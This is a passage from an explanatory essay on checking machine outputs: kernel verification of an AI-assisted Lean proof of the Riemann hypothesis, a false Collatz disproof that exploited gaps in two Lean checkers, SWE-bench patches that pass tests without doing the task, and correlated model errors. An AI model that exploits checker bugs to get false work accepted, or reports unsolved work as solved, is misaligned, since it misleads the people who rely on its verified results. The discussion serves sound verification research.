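A declaration is a single definition, axiom or theorem. Running a checker on the export is safer than replaying modules from Lean's own stored files, because replaying relies on those files being structurally correct, as The Lean Language Reference notes. The export is also plain data, so although any malicious code in Alpöge's source files could have run during compilation, it couldn't interfere with a checker that somebody ran later on another machine. By the next day Lean's official kernel had also accepted the export.

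Two results in the log came from limits in the checkers and aren't evidence against the proof. Five modules exceeded lean4lean's default step limit and passed when Sutherland raised it. The versions of con-leche and its sister program con-ron that came with Lean 4.36 declined the proof because they didn't support one of its data types, so they were incomplete in the sense used earlier. A newer con-leche supported the data type and accepted the proof.

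On November 25, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten version. It proves the same five statements in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein ran comparator on it in its strictest mode, and after five hours all six kernels had accepted it. The new version is far easier for other people to check, though it hardly counts as a second proof because it rewrites the same argument.

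It may also help if people understand the argument, but that is taking much longer than checking it. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the proof for the zeta function with the help of three AI systems. His working draft of November 22 reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses, stated in classical terms, and proves none of them outright.

### What remains in the trusted base

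Nobody has to trust Alpöge, Claude or any of the 17 million lines. What remains is:

- Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, including its definition of the zeta function.
- Lean's logic with its three axioms, which must be free of contradictions.
- The kernels, at least one of which must have been right to accept the proof.
- The tools that compare the statements.
- The program that exports the challenge file.
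- The compilers, operating systems and processors that all of this runs on.

The exporter matters less than it might seem. If it corrupted the proof, the kernels would either reject the result or accept a different valid proof of the same theorem. To cause a false acceptance, it would have to corrupt the statement in the same way in both the challenge and the proof, since otherwise the comparison would fail. A random hardware fault is also unlikely to explain a false acceptance when dozens of people have produced the same file on different machines.

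Claude helped to produce the proof and wrote con-leche, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The producer and the checkers are therefore less separate than one would want. But the verdicts came from ordinary programs, and Sutherland has published the files and logs, so a false report would be easy to expose. Anyone with a large enough machine can repeat the con-leche run in a few minutes. Chris Bailey developed Nanoda, so one verdict also comes from a program written outside Anthropic.

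### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Four months earlier, Lean's kernel had accepted a false theorem. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has found a starting number that doesn't reach 1.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published Lean code, written with AI help, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The code contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof in Lean. Everything follows from a contradiction, so anyone who could prove `False` could also prove the Collatz conjecture, its negation, or the Riemann hypothesis.

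In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, traces the flaw to how the kernel handled nested inductive types. A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its values. The type is nested if its definition places it inside another type, such as a tree defined as a node with a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates such a definition into a simpler one. If the outer type had a parameter that its data never used, the parameter dropped out in translation, and the kernel never checked what the user had put there. De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake and not a flaw in Lean's logic.

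The false proof contained an expression that extracted one part of a larger structure, in a place that Lean's kernel didn't check. Nanoda did check that place, but it had an unrelated bug and didn't check the name of the structure's type in expressions of this kind.

| | The unused parameter | The name of the structure's type |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, before the fix | Not checked | Hidden in the unchecked parameter |
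| Nanoda, a week out of date | Checked | Not checked |

Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and the fix was about a week old when the kernel bug became known. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. The computer scientist Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the kernel fix, suggested another explanation, that models had recently become good enough to find such bugs.

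Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report. Ordinary Lean code couldn't have triggered the bug, because the part of Lean that reads source files catches the bad expression. An attacker had to write a program that passed the definition straight to the kernel. Some people therefore suggested restricting such programs. De Moura rejected this, since an attacker could also write Lean's stored files directly or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel itself has to reject bad definitions wherever they come from.

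The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release note for the fix, warns that the exploit worked even through comparator, one of the usual precautions. That made it more serious than a bug Patrick Hulin found a week earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug required a malicious program to run in the same process as the kernel, which comparator prevents, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

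### Do independent checkers help?

The case started an argument about whether independent checkers are worth having. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on his blog Machine Logic, that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel let through. Lean stores complete proofs so that independent checkers can check them, and this takes a great deal of memory. Paulson objects to using that much memory for a backup that can fail too.

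He prefers a design that Robin Milner developed about fifty years ago. In it, a theorem is a type of data that a program can create only by calling the functions for the rules of logic. The programming language enforces this, so anything of type "theorem" must have come from valid steps, and the system can discard them.

Paulson also thinks kernels like Lean's contain too much. Isabelle and its relatives start from a few basic principles and construct recursive functions and inductive types from them, outside the kernel. This is laborious, but a mistake in the construction can't produce a contradiction. Lean builds inductive types into the kernel, which is where the Collatz bug was. Paulson admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, but says they have been few.

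In a postmortem published two days later, de Moura defends independent checking. A false theorem got through only because somebody combined separate bugs in two programs, and one of those bugs already had a fix. The current version of nanoda would have caught the false theorem. He also reports that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find other programming mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them.

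That largely answers Paulson, though people were deliberately looking for these bugs. De Moura doesn't describe a case where nanoda exposed a false theorem that somebody had already relied on.

A second checker protects better against honest mistakes than against cheating. To pass both programs, an honest mistake would have to fall by chance into a gap they share. Someone who wants to cheat can test a false proof against both programs before publishing it, and look for a way to exploit a different gap in each. The Collatz file shows that this is possible. A second checker also provides less protection if parts of its design come from the first. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Mario Carneiro had carried over the kernel's handling of inductive types.

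In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to, only publicity stunts that made it look that way. This is somewhat reassuring, but a proof producer that is rewarded whenever a checker accepts its output has an incentive to find such bugs.

Paulson is right that stored proofs are a burden. Sutherland estimates that repeating the full comparator run on the Riemann hypothesis takes about 100 gigabytes of memory. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, concedes that the current method doesn't scale to the largest projects, one of which has over 50 million lines. But because the proof was stored, people could check Alpöge's theorem with different programs without running his code again. Lean's developers also seem to have accepted Paulson's other point, since they are now simplifying the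 kernel's logic.

### Kernels that come with a proof

After the Collatz case, Lean's developers encouraged more people to write checkers. Their public comparison site, the Lean Kernel Arena, listed 36 checkers by December. They also added a command that runs a proof through a hardened version of the official kernel and five other kernels. More checkers make it harder to find a gap that all of them share but can't rule one out, so Breitner wanted a checker that provably had no gap.

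On July 30 Breitner asked Claude to help him build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory. For every proof it accepted, the checker would produce evidence that the proof was sound, much like the certifying algorithms described earlier. It eventually handled a good part of Mathlib, but producing the evidence made it too slow for practical use, and he abandoned it.

A single proof covers every run of Breitner's next checker, con-leche, so it doesn't need to produce evidence for each one. De Moura reports that Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under Breitner's close supervision. The proof interprets Lean in set theory. Each type becomes a set, and the objects of that type become its members. A statement in Lean is a type whose members are its proofs, so `False`, which should have no proofs, becomes the empty set. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts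 fits this interpretation. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible.

This rules out any programming mistake in con-leche that would let it accept a proof of `False`. It also shows that Lean's logic contains no contradiction, as long as set theory doesn't. The proof has to make some assumption like this because, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The extra assurance doesn't make con-leche slower, and on Mathlib it executes about 31 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel.

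Con-leche could still fail if the Lean compiler mistranslated it or if Lean's runtime, the code that supports a Lean program while it runs, had a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's checking algorithm. The two languages' compilers and runtimes are very unlikely to share a bug, so a proof that passes both checkers is much safer to trust than a proof that passes one.

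This is circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. If that kernel had another bug, and Claude's proof depended on it, the proof would no longer guarantee that con-leche is correct. But for Lean to accept a false Riemann hypothesis, con-leche would also have to contain a real mistake, and Alpöge's proof would have to trigger it while passing both nanoda and the official kernel.

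Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4, two relatives of Isabelle with very small kernels, to people whose main concern is soundness. He calls Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, "the ultimate".

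## Checking by tests, recomputation and second opinions

Most machine outputs come without a certificate, including nearly all software, data analyses and answers to factual questions. People usually test these by giving the program an input and checking whether the output is right. This requires a way of knowing the right output, which software engineers call an *oracle*. Often they don't have one, and this is known as the *oracle problem*. For example, if a program forecasts that a river will rise to 3.2 meters tomorrow, nobody can tell today whether that is correct, and by tomorrow it may be too late to act.

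### Substitutes for a known answer

The usual substitute is a *test suite*, a collection of inputs whose correct outputs somebody has worked out beforehand. It covers only cases that somebody could solve in advance.

A tester can also recompute the answer with a program that is too slow for everyday use but simple enough to trust. For example, fast methods for finding the smallest circle that encloses a set of points are intricate. A slower, simpler program can try every circle that has two of the points at opposite ends of a diameter, and every circle that passes through three of them, and keep the smallest one that encloses the whole set. That means 1,330 circles for 20 points, which a computer handles at once, but more than 160 billion for 10,000 points. The tester therefore runs both programs on thousands of small random sets and looks for disagreements. This comparison will miss a fault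 that appears only on large sets.

*Metamorphic testing* needs no right answers at all. The tester checks a relation that must hold between several outputs. For example, nobody has to know the sine of 1 to know that

$$\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$$

Since $\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$, a sine program should return the same value for $1$ and $\pi - 1$. A program that mistakes radians for degrees returns about 0.017 and 0.037, so at least one of those outputs must be wrong. Blum and Kannan's checks on addition programs, described earlier, use the same idea.

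Comparing outputs on related inputs also works for the problem of finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Suppose a program always returns the circle that passes through all three. For $(0,0)$, $(4,0)$ and $(2,1)$ it gives a radius of 2.5, although a circle of radius 2 is enough. A tester who doesn't know the correct radius can move the third point to $(2,\tfrac12)$, which lies inside the original triangle. Any circle that enclosed the old points also encloses the new one, so the smallest radius can't increase. The program's answer rises to 4.25, which exposes the fault.

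Passing such a test proves much less than failing it. A program that always returns 0 satisfies the sine relation, and so does one that returns $-\sin(x)$. Testers therefore combine several relations with a few known values, such as $\sin(\pi/2) = 1$, which would catch both programs. In a data analysis, shuffling the rows of a table or entering every row twice shouldn't change an average, but an analysis that passes both tests could still be averaging the wrong column.

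Testers can check a language model's factual claims in a similar way. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) ask a model separately whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. If the model answers yes to both, one answer is wrong, and the tester can see this without doing the arithmetic. But the test misses a model that answers yes only to the false claim, because its answers are consistent.

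### What passing tests shows

Suppose a program gives wrong outputs on a fraction $p$ of inputs, and a tester draws $n$ inputs at random. The program passes every test with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find the failure rate at which this would be a one-in-twenty stroke of luck, set

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly $-3$. So if 300 random tests all pass, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. This means that a program with a failure rate of 1 percent or more would get through at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that 95 percent of the programs that pass are this good, since that also depends on how many bad programs people submit.

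The bound holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the tests. For example, a program that mishandles February 29 has about an 80 percent chance of passing 300 tests on days drawn at random from a four-year calendar. Its overall failure rate is indeed below 1 percent, but it fails every time for someone born on February 29. An experienced tester would try that date first, which is why hand-picked tests often find more faults than random ones, but they don't provide a bound like $3/n$.

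Testing can't confirm very low failure rates in practice. To show with the same confidence that a flight-control program fails less than once in a billion hours, somebody would have to run it for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing can't establish reliability this high. They say the same of systems that run several versions of a program as backups for one another, because nobody can show by experiment that the versions fail independently.

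### AI-written patches that pass the tests

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives an AI model the code of a real open-source project and a description of a problem with it. The model must write a *patch*, a set of changes that fixes the problem. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark then runs tests that failed before the human programmers' own fix and should now pass, along with a selection of older tests that should still pass.

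*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the evaluation organization METR, compares test results with the judgment of maintainers, the people who look after such code. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. METR found that they would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. Maintainers also reject some human-written patches, so METR had them review a sample of these as a baseline and adjusted for this.

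A refused patch isn't always wrong. daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a summary of the study, lists poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failures in core functionality among the reasons for refusal. Patches that failed in core functionality had passed the tests without doing the task. METR points out that the models, which date from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would. The result is therefore better evidence about the tests than about what current models can do.

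*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) looks for wrong behavior more directly. Its tool, PatchDiff, generates new tests on which an AI-written patch and the human one behave differently. This again relies on comparison with a second program, here the human fix, which nobody has when the bug is new. The study also found that the benchmark overstated performance by leaving out test files that the human fix hadn't changed.

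A test is even weaker evidence if the producer knew it in advance. If the tests for a square-root function use only 4, 9 and 16, a program that stores those three answers will pass. Something similar can happen without deliberate cheating. In February 2026, OpenAI argued that SWE-bench Verified no longer measures progress well (Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*). It blamed problems with the tests and also contamination, meaning that a model may have seen the problem or its solution during training. A fix recalled from memory can be correct, but it is weak evidence of how the model will handle the next bug. The $3/n$ bound applies only if someone draws the tests after the program is final, just as the checker in Freivalds's method draws its random vector only after the producer has committed to an answer.

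### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Agreement between separately written programs looks like a good substitute for an oracle. In the 1970s, engineers proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams each write a program for the same specification, all the programs run on each input, and the system uses the majority's output. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if the programs disagreed for long. Swedish railways used a similar arrangement around Gothenburg, where a disagreement turned the signals red. Some advocates also hoped to save on testing by running huge numbers of inputs and counting an output as correct whenever the programs agreed.

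All this relies on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The experimenters ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program that had already gone through several million tests.

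Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, or 0.97 percent. This fits the rule above that 200 passes put the failure rate below 1.5 percent. A program as bad as the worst one would still pass 200 random tests about one time in seven.

If program $i$ fails on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs and the failures are independent, the chances that no program fails on a given input, and that exactly one does, are

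$$P_0 = \prod_i (1-p_i), \qquad P_1 = P_0 \sum_i \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The remaining probability, $1 - P_0 - P_1$, is the chance that two or more fail together. Over a million inputs, this gives an expected 127 joint failures, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

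The shared mistakes were often subtle. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not always with rounded numbers. Others checked for only one of the two ways that three points can lie on a line. Programs from universities 3,000 miles apart failed on the same inputs, so the students had not copied. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

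Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson's experiment was a small classroom project. They thought a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and they pointed to their own study of six programs, in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than the critics' programs had in the studies that reported failure rates. They added that different faults can cause failures on the same input, and that the six-program study had not reported a test of whether the programs failed independently. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 other programs and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently. The critics could still be right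 that a better process produces fewer shared faults, but they offered no experiment showing this.

The reply also shows that voting helped. On average, a single program failed on 700 inputs per million, while a group of three deciding by majority failed on about 40. But the programs' published failure rates imply that groups of three would have failed on only about one input per million if the programs had failed independently.

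### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Over a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

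The most common fault was the one in the circle example above. The specification called for the smallest circle enclosing three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by different companies' models, and many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues still recommend voting, because it reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed. Those figures make voting look a little better than it is. A single bad program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the original average, and any vote with two better programs would have contained it. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed at all. Simple counting shows that 10,296 of the groups that never failed had at least two of these programs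 as members, so they could hardly have gone wrong. Voting clearly protected against an unusually bad program, but it did much less against the shared mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tried this on a wider range of problems and models, with 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 percent, less than half the gain it would have given if the programs had failed independently. Even programs that failed on different inputs often contained the same underlying fault.

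### How often language models are wrong together

Factual answers and judgments often can't be checked by running a test, so people ask another model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Errors matched more often among more accurate models. Although these models make fewer mistakes, asking a similar model is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

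Asking the same model again is an even weaker check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. When at least 80 percent of the answers OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave to a hard science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. Agreement was a better guide on competition mathematics, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999 and repeated attempts are less likely to give the same wrong answer.

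Panels of different models do better than this, but not as well as their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that would carry as much information is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi},$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Kohli chose many items on which people disagree, and counted the majority of 100 human readers as correct, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

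A majority vote can also reject the right answer when only one model gives it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of its questions. But the vote did worse than the best single model, because models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

| Test | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
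| Colombian law, 15 models | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Kohli, whether one sentence follows from another, 9 models | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, same task with other sentences | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |

A user without an answer key doesn't know which model is best, so voting can still be sensible. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a more favorable result, that agreement across separately trained models can select correct answers better than models trained to score reasoning step by step. It says this depends mainly on the models making different errors, which is consistent with the less favorable results.

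### Three checkers who miss the same errors

Suppose three checkers each miss 10 percent of errors, and a user accepts an output only if all three accept it. If they miss errors independently, an error gets past all of them with probability $0.1^3$, or 0.1 percent.

Now suppose half of each checker's misses are common to all three. Then 5 percent of errors are invisible to everyone. For each checker to miss 10 percent overall, it must also miss about 5.3 percent of the remaining errors, and

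$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^3 \approx 0.0501.$$

About 5 percent of errors now get past all three checkers, fifty times as many as before. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot barely helps, since even a hundred of them would miss that 5 percent.

The error rate also depends on the rule for combining verdicts. Suppose each of three checkers misses 10 percent of errors. If two acceptances are enough, 2.8 percent of errors get through when the checkers are independent and 5.8 percent when they share half their misses. Requiring all three to accept lets fewer errors through but rejects more correct outputs. If each checker independently rejects 10 percent of correct outputs, the user loses 27 percent of them.

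The formula above is a special case of one in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), which also measures directly how often all models fail on the same problem. All 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no method of choosing among their answers could have got those right. Some of these failures may come from mistakes in the answer key, which is worth checking when 67 models fail together. Chen also proves that knowing how often each pair of models fails together isn't enough to work out how often they all do, so that has to be counted.

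### Making checks more independent

The surest way is to use a different kind of check. Another model asked to write the missile program may well produce the same wrong circle, but moving one point and rerunning the program exposes the error. For a factual answer, looking up the original document is better than asking a second model, which has probably learned from the same web pages.

It also helps if the person who writes the tests has seen only the specification, not the program. Knight and Leveson cite a study in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures, and suggest that people who write tests make the same mistakes as people who write programs. When one model writes both the code and the tests, a misreading of the specification will probably end up in both.

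When the only available checkers are models, the choice of model matters most. Nogueira and colleagues found that voting among three programs written by the same model achieved 27 percent of the gain that independent programs would give, compared with 44 percent for programs written by different models. Changing the programming language helped less, and rewording the request barely helped. But a model from another company won't necessarily catch more errors. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of classifiers that read a model's internal activity to judge whether a claim is true. Pairs from different model families had less correlated errors, yet both classifiers accepted the same false claim about as often as in pairs from the same family. Accuracy had more influence. Chen likewise found that mixing strong and weak models usually gave worse results, while a group of equally accurate models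 beat repeated answers from the best one by about 3 percentage points on average. It therefore makes sense to select checkers for accuracy first, and then to choose accurate ones that fail on different questions.

A user can also plant known errors to measure how often all the checkers miss the same one. If the user plants 200 errors in otherwise correct work and each is caught by at least one checker, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of 1.5 percent on the rate of joint misses. This bound holds only for errors like the planted ones, and errors that people think to plant may be easier to spot than the ones a machine makes.

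## How right answers come from wrong reasoning

Ana, the pupil from earlier, struck out the sixes in 16/64 and got 1/4, which is the right answer. Her method also works for 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. But there are 360 fractions less than 1 in which both numbers have two nonzero digits and the top number ends with the digit that the bottom one begins with, and her method gives the wrong answer for the other 356. If the teacher happened to set one of the four that work, she would have to read Ana's working to notice the problem.

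A faulty derivation can end in a right answer because the solver guessed luckily, made errors that cancelled or disappeared, used a clue that happened to correlate with the answer, or already knew the answer. Some of these produce right answers much more often than others, which affects how much we can infer about the reasoning from a right answer.

### Lucky guesses

Suppose 1,000 people answer a question with four options. Of these, 600 reason correctly and choose the right one. The other 400 reason badly and do no better than chance, so about 100 of them are right too. About 100 of the 700 right answers, or 14 percent, therefore come from faulty reasoning.

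In general, let $s$ be the share of derivations that are correct and $g$ the chance that a faulty one still gives the right answer. The right answers then make up a share $s + (1-s)g$ of the total, and the part of them that comes from faulty derivations is

$$\frac{(1-s)g}{s + (1-s)g}.$$

If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 instead of one of four options, the chance $g$ of reaching it by luck is about 1/1,000, and the share of right answers that are lucky falls from 14 percent to less than 0.1 percent. That share also depends heavily on how many solvers reason correctly. If only a tenth do, it is 69 percent for the four-option question.

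If each person answers three different questions of the same kind, a guesser has to be lucky three times, so $g$ falls to $(1/4)^3$, or 1/64. With $s = 0.6$, only 1 percent of those who get all three right were guessing. Asking the same question three times helps less, because a solver may repeat the same guess, as language models often do.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI model's lucky answer to a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions for AI models. The question asked how a mute changes the numbers in a model of a violin, and whether the last number in the affected group goes up or down. The AI model answered "down" because the amplitude falls. The last number was actually a frequency, but that also falls because the mute adds mass, so the answer was right. When there are only two possible answers,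 bad reasoning will often lead to the right one.

The formula assumes that correct reasoning always ends in a right answer, which isn't quite true. In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a problem about a steel beam loaded 30 percent beyond the point of collapse. The model wrote that the load exceeded the limit, then reported the problem as solved.

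### Errors that cancel or disappear

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that has to find 15 percent of 80. It multiplies 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15, then miscalculates the product as 12 instead of 16. The two mistakes cancel out, because 15 percent of 80 is 12.

The cancellation here looks like an accident, but some errors cancel every time. In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley accused users of calculus, then fairly new, of relying on such errors. *De Motu and The Analyst* (1992) reprints his argument, which concerns the tangent to a parabola. For example, the tangent to the curve $y^2 = 4x$ at the point $(1,2)$ has slope 1. A mathematician of Berkeley's time could find this slope by moving a short way along the curve and dividing the rise by the horizontal distance. Suppose the move is 3 units to the right, to $x = 4$.

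1. The mathematician treats the curve between the two points as a straight line lying along the tangent. This is a mistake, because the curve rises by 2, from 2 to 4, while the tangent rises by 3.
2. To find the rise $r$, the mathematician puts the new point into the equation of the curve. This gives $(2+r)^2 = 16$, or $4r + r^2 = 12$. The mathematician then drops $r^2$ as too small to matter and gets $r = 3$, which is also a mistake.

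The slope comes out as 3/3, or 1, which is right. The second mistake makes the rise too large by exactly the amount the curve falls short of the tangent.

Mathematicians defended the method by saying the steps were infinitely small, so the errors didn't matter. Berkeley replied that the answer comes out the same if the step is "a Foot or a Yard long", so smallness can't be why the answer is right. He wrote that by a "twofold mistake" they had arrived "though not at Science, yet at Truth". He also rejected the argument that the principles must be sound if the conclusions are true, because a false premise can lead to a true conclusion.

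Douglas Jesseph, who edited the reprint, points out that Berkeley never showed that errors cancel in every use of calculus. Mathematicians later used limits to justify the method properly. It had already been reliable, even though the usual explanation was wrong.

An error can also have no effect on the answer because the question is too coarse. In another case from Yeadon and colleagues, the model had to count how many of a set of calculated values were below 14. It wrongly argued that two of them were equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

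### Why faulty programs pass tests

Software testers call a right output from a faulty program coincidental correctness. Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues (2018), in *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*, list three conditions that must all hold before a fault shows up in the output:

1. The program reaches the faulty code.
2. The faulty code corrupts the program's state, meaning that something the program has stored becomes wrong.
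3. The corruption reaches the output.

Suppose a program should report whether the square of $x$ is more than 5, but the programmer wrote `x + x` instead of `x * x`. A separate line returns "no" immediately when $x$ is 0.

| $x$ | $x + x$ | $x \cdot x$ | Program's output | Right output | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not computed | not computed | no | no | The program never reaches the fault |
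| 2 | 4 | 4 | no | no | It reaches the fault, but the value is right |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | yes | yes | The value is wrong, but both numbers are more than 5 |
| −3 | −6 | 9 | no | yes | The fault shows |

A tester who tried only 0, 2 and 3 would find nothing wrong. Comparisons like "more than 5" often hide errors because they give the same result for many different values. Taking a remainder can also hide errors, since 7 and 15 both leave 3 when divided by 4.

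Abou Assi and colleagues measured how common this is using Defects4J, a collection of 395 real bugs from six Java projects, along with the fixes and the projects' tests. They added code that recorded which of the three conditions each test met. Among the tests that called the faulty method (a named block of code), 47 percent reached the fault without corrupting the state. Another 30 percent corrupted the state and still passed. Fewer than 1 percent failed, and for each of those, 38 passed despite a corrupted state. One project, a compiler, supplied most of these tests, but even without it the ratio was 7 to 1.

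Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*, seem to contradict this. They generated new inputs for 386 of the same bugs and found practically no cases where a corruption disappeared before the faulty method returned its result. But when they ran the whole compiler on real files, the rate was 11.4 percent. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because when Abou Assi and colleagues looked at where corruptions vanished in two other programs, it was always after the faulty method had finished. Since a wrong value tends to disappear only after leaving the method that produced it, there is reason to check intermediate values when testing a whole program, as Jahangirova and colleagues recommend.

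Nobody has a single good figure for how common coincidental correctness is. Jahangirova and colleagues list earlier studies with rates from about 5 to 78 percent, but these studies measure different things, and most used faults that the researchers planted.

The simplest way to miss a fault is to have no test that reaches it. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) reports that AI-written fixes can fail unnoticed because the project's test suite lacks the relevant test. Some of the incorrect fixes changed nothing in the code, and even an empty fix passes if no test reaches the original bug.

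### Shortcuts

A learned system may rely on a clue that goes with the right answer in its training examples but has nothing to do with why the answer is right. AI researchers call this shortcut learning. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from different hospitals. About a third of the images from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent at another. The networks could identify an image's hospital almost perfectly, so they could score well partly by recognizing it. A network trained on images from these two hospitals did clearly worse on images from a third hospital.

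Testing on more X-rays from the original hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the clue would still have predicted the right answer. A tester needs cases where the clue suggests the wrong answer, such as X-rays of healthy patients from the hospital with many pneumonia cases.

Tests of current models can contain shortcuts too. Yang and Wang ask models about beams and spinning disks, some of which could not survive the stated load or speed. In an earlier version of their test, ranking the problems by load or speed alone would have put an impossible problem above a possible one in 94 to 100 percent of comparisons. A model could have done well by rejecting large numbers, without calculating any limit.

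For the new version, Yang and Wang set each load or speed as a percentage above or below that design's limit. The same ranking now scored 48 to 57 percent, about as well as a coin toss. They don't show that any model had used the shortcut, but right answers on the old test couldn't have ruled it out.

### Answers the solver already knew

If a model saw a question and its answer during training, it may give the right answer even when its reasoning is wrong. Recall works well for a question about the capital of Australia, but a recalled answer to a calculation is no evidence that the model could do the next one. Using questions with more possible answers doesn't prevent recall, since a model can remember a three-digit number as easily as a letter from A to D.

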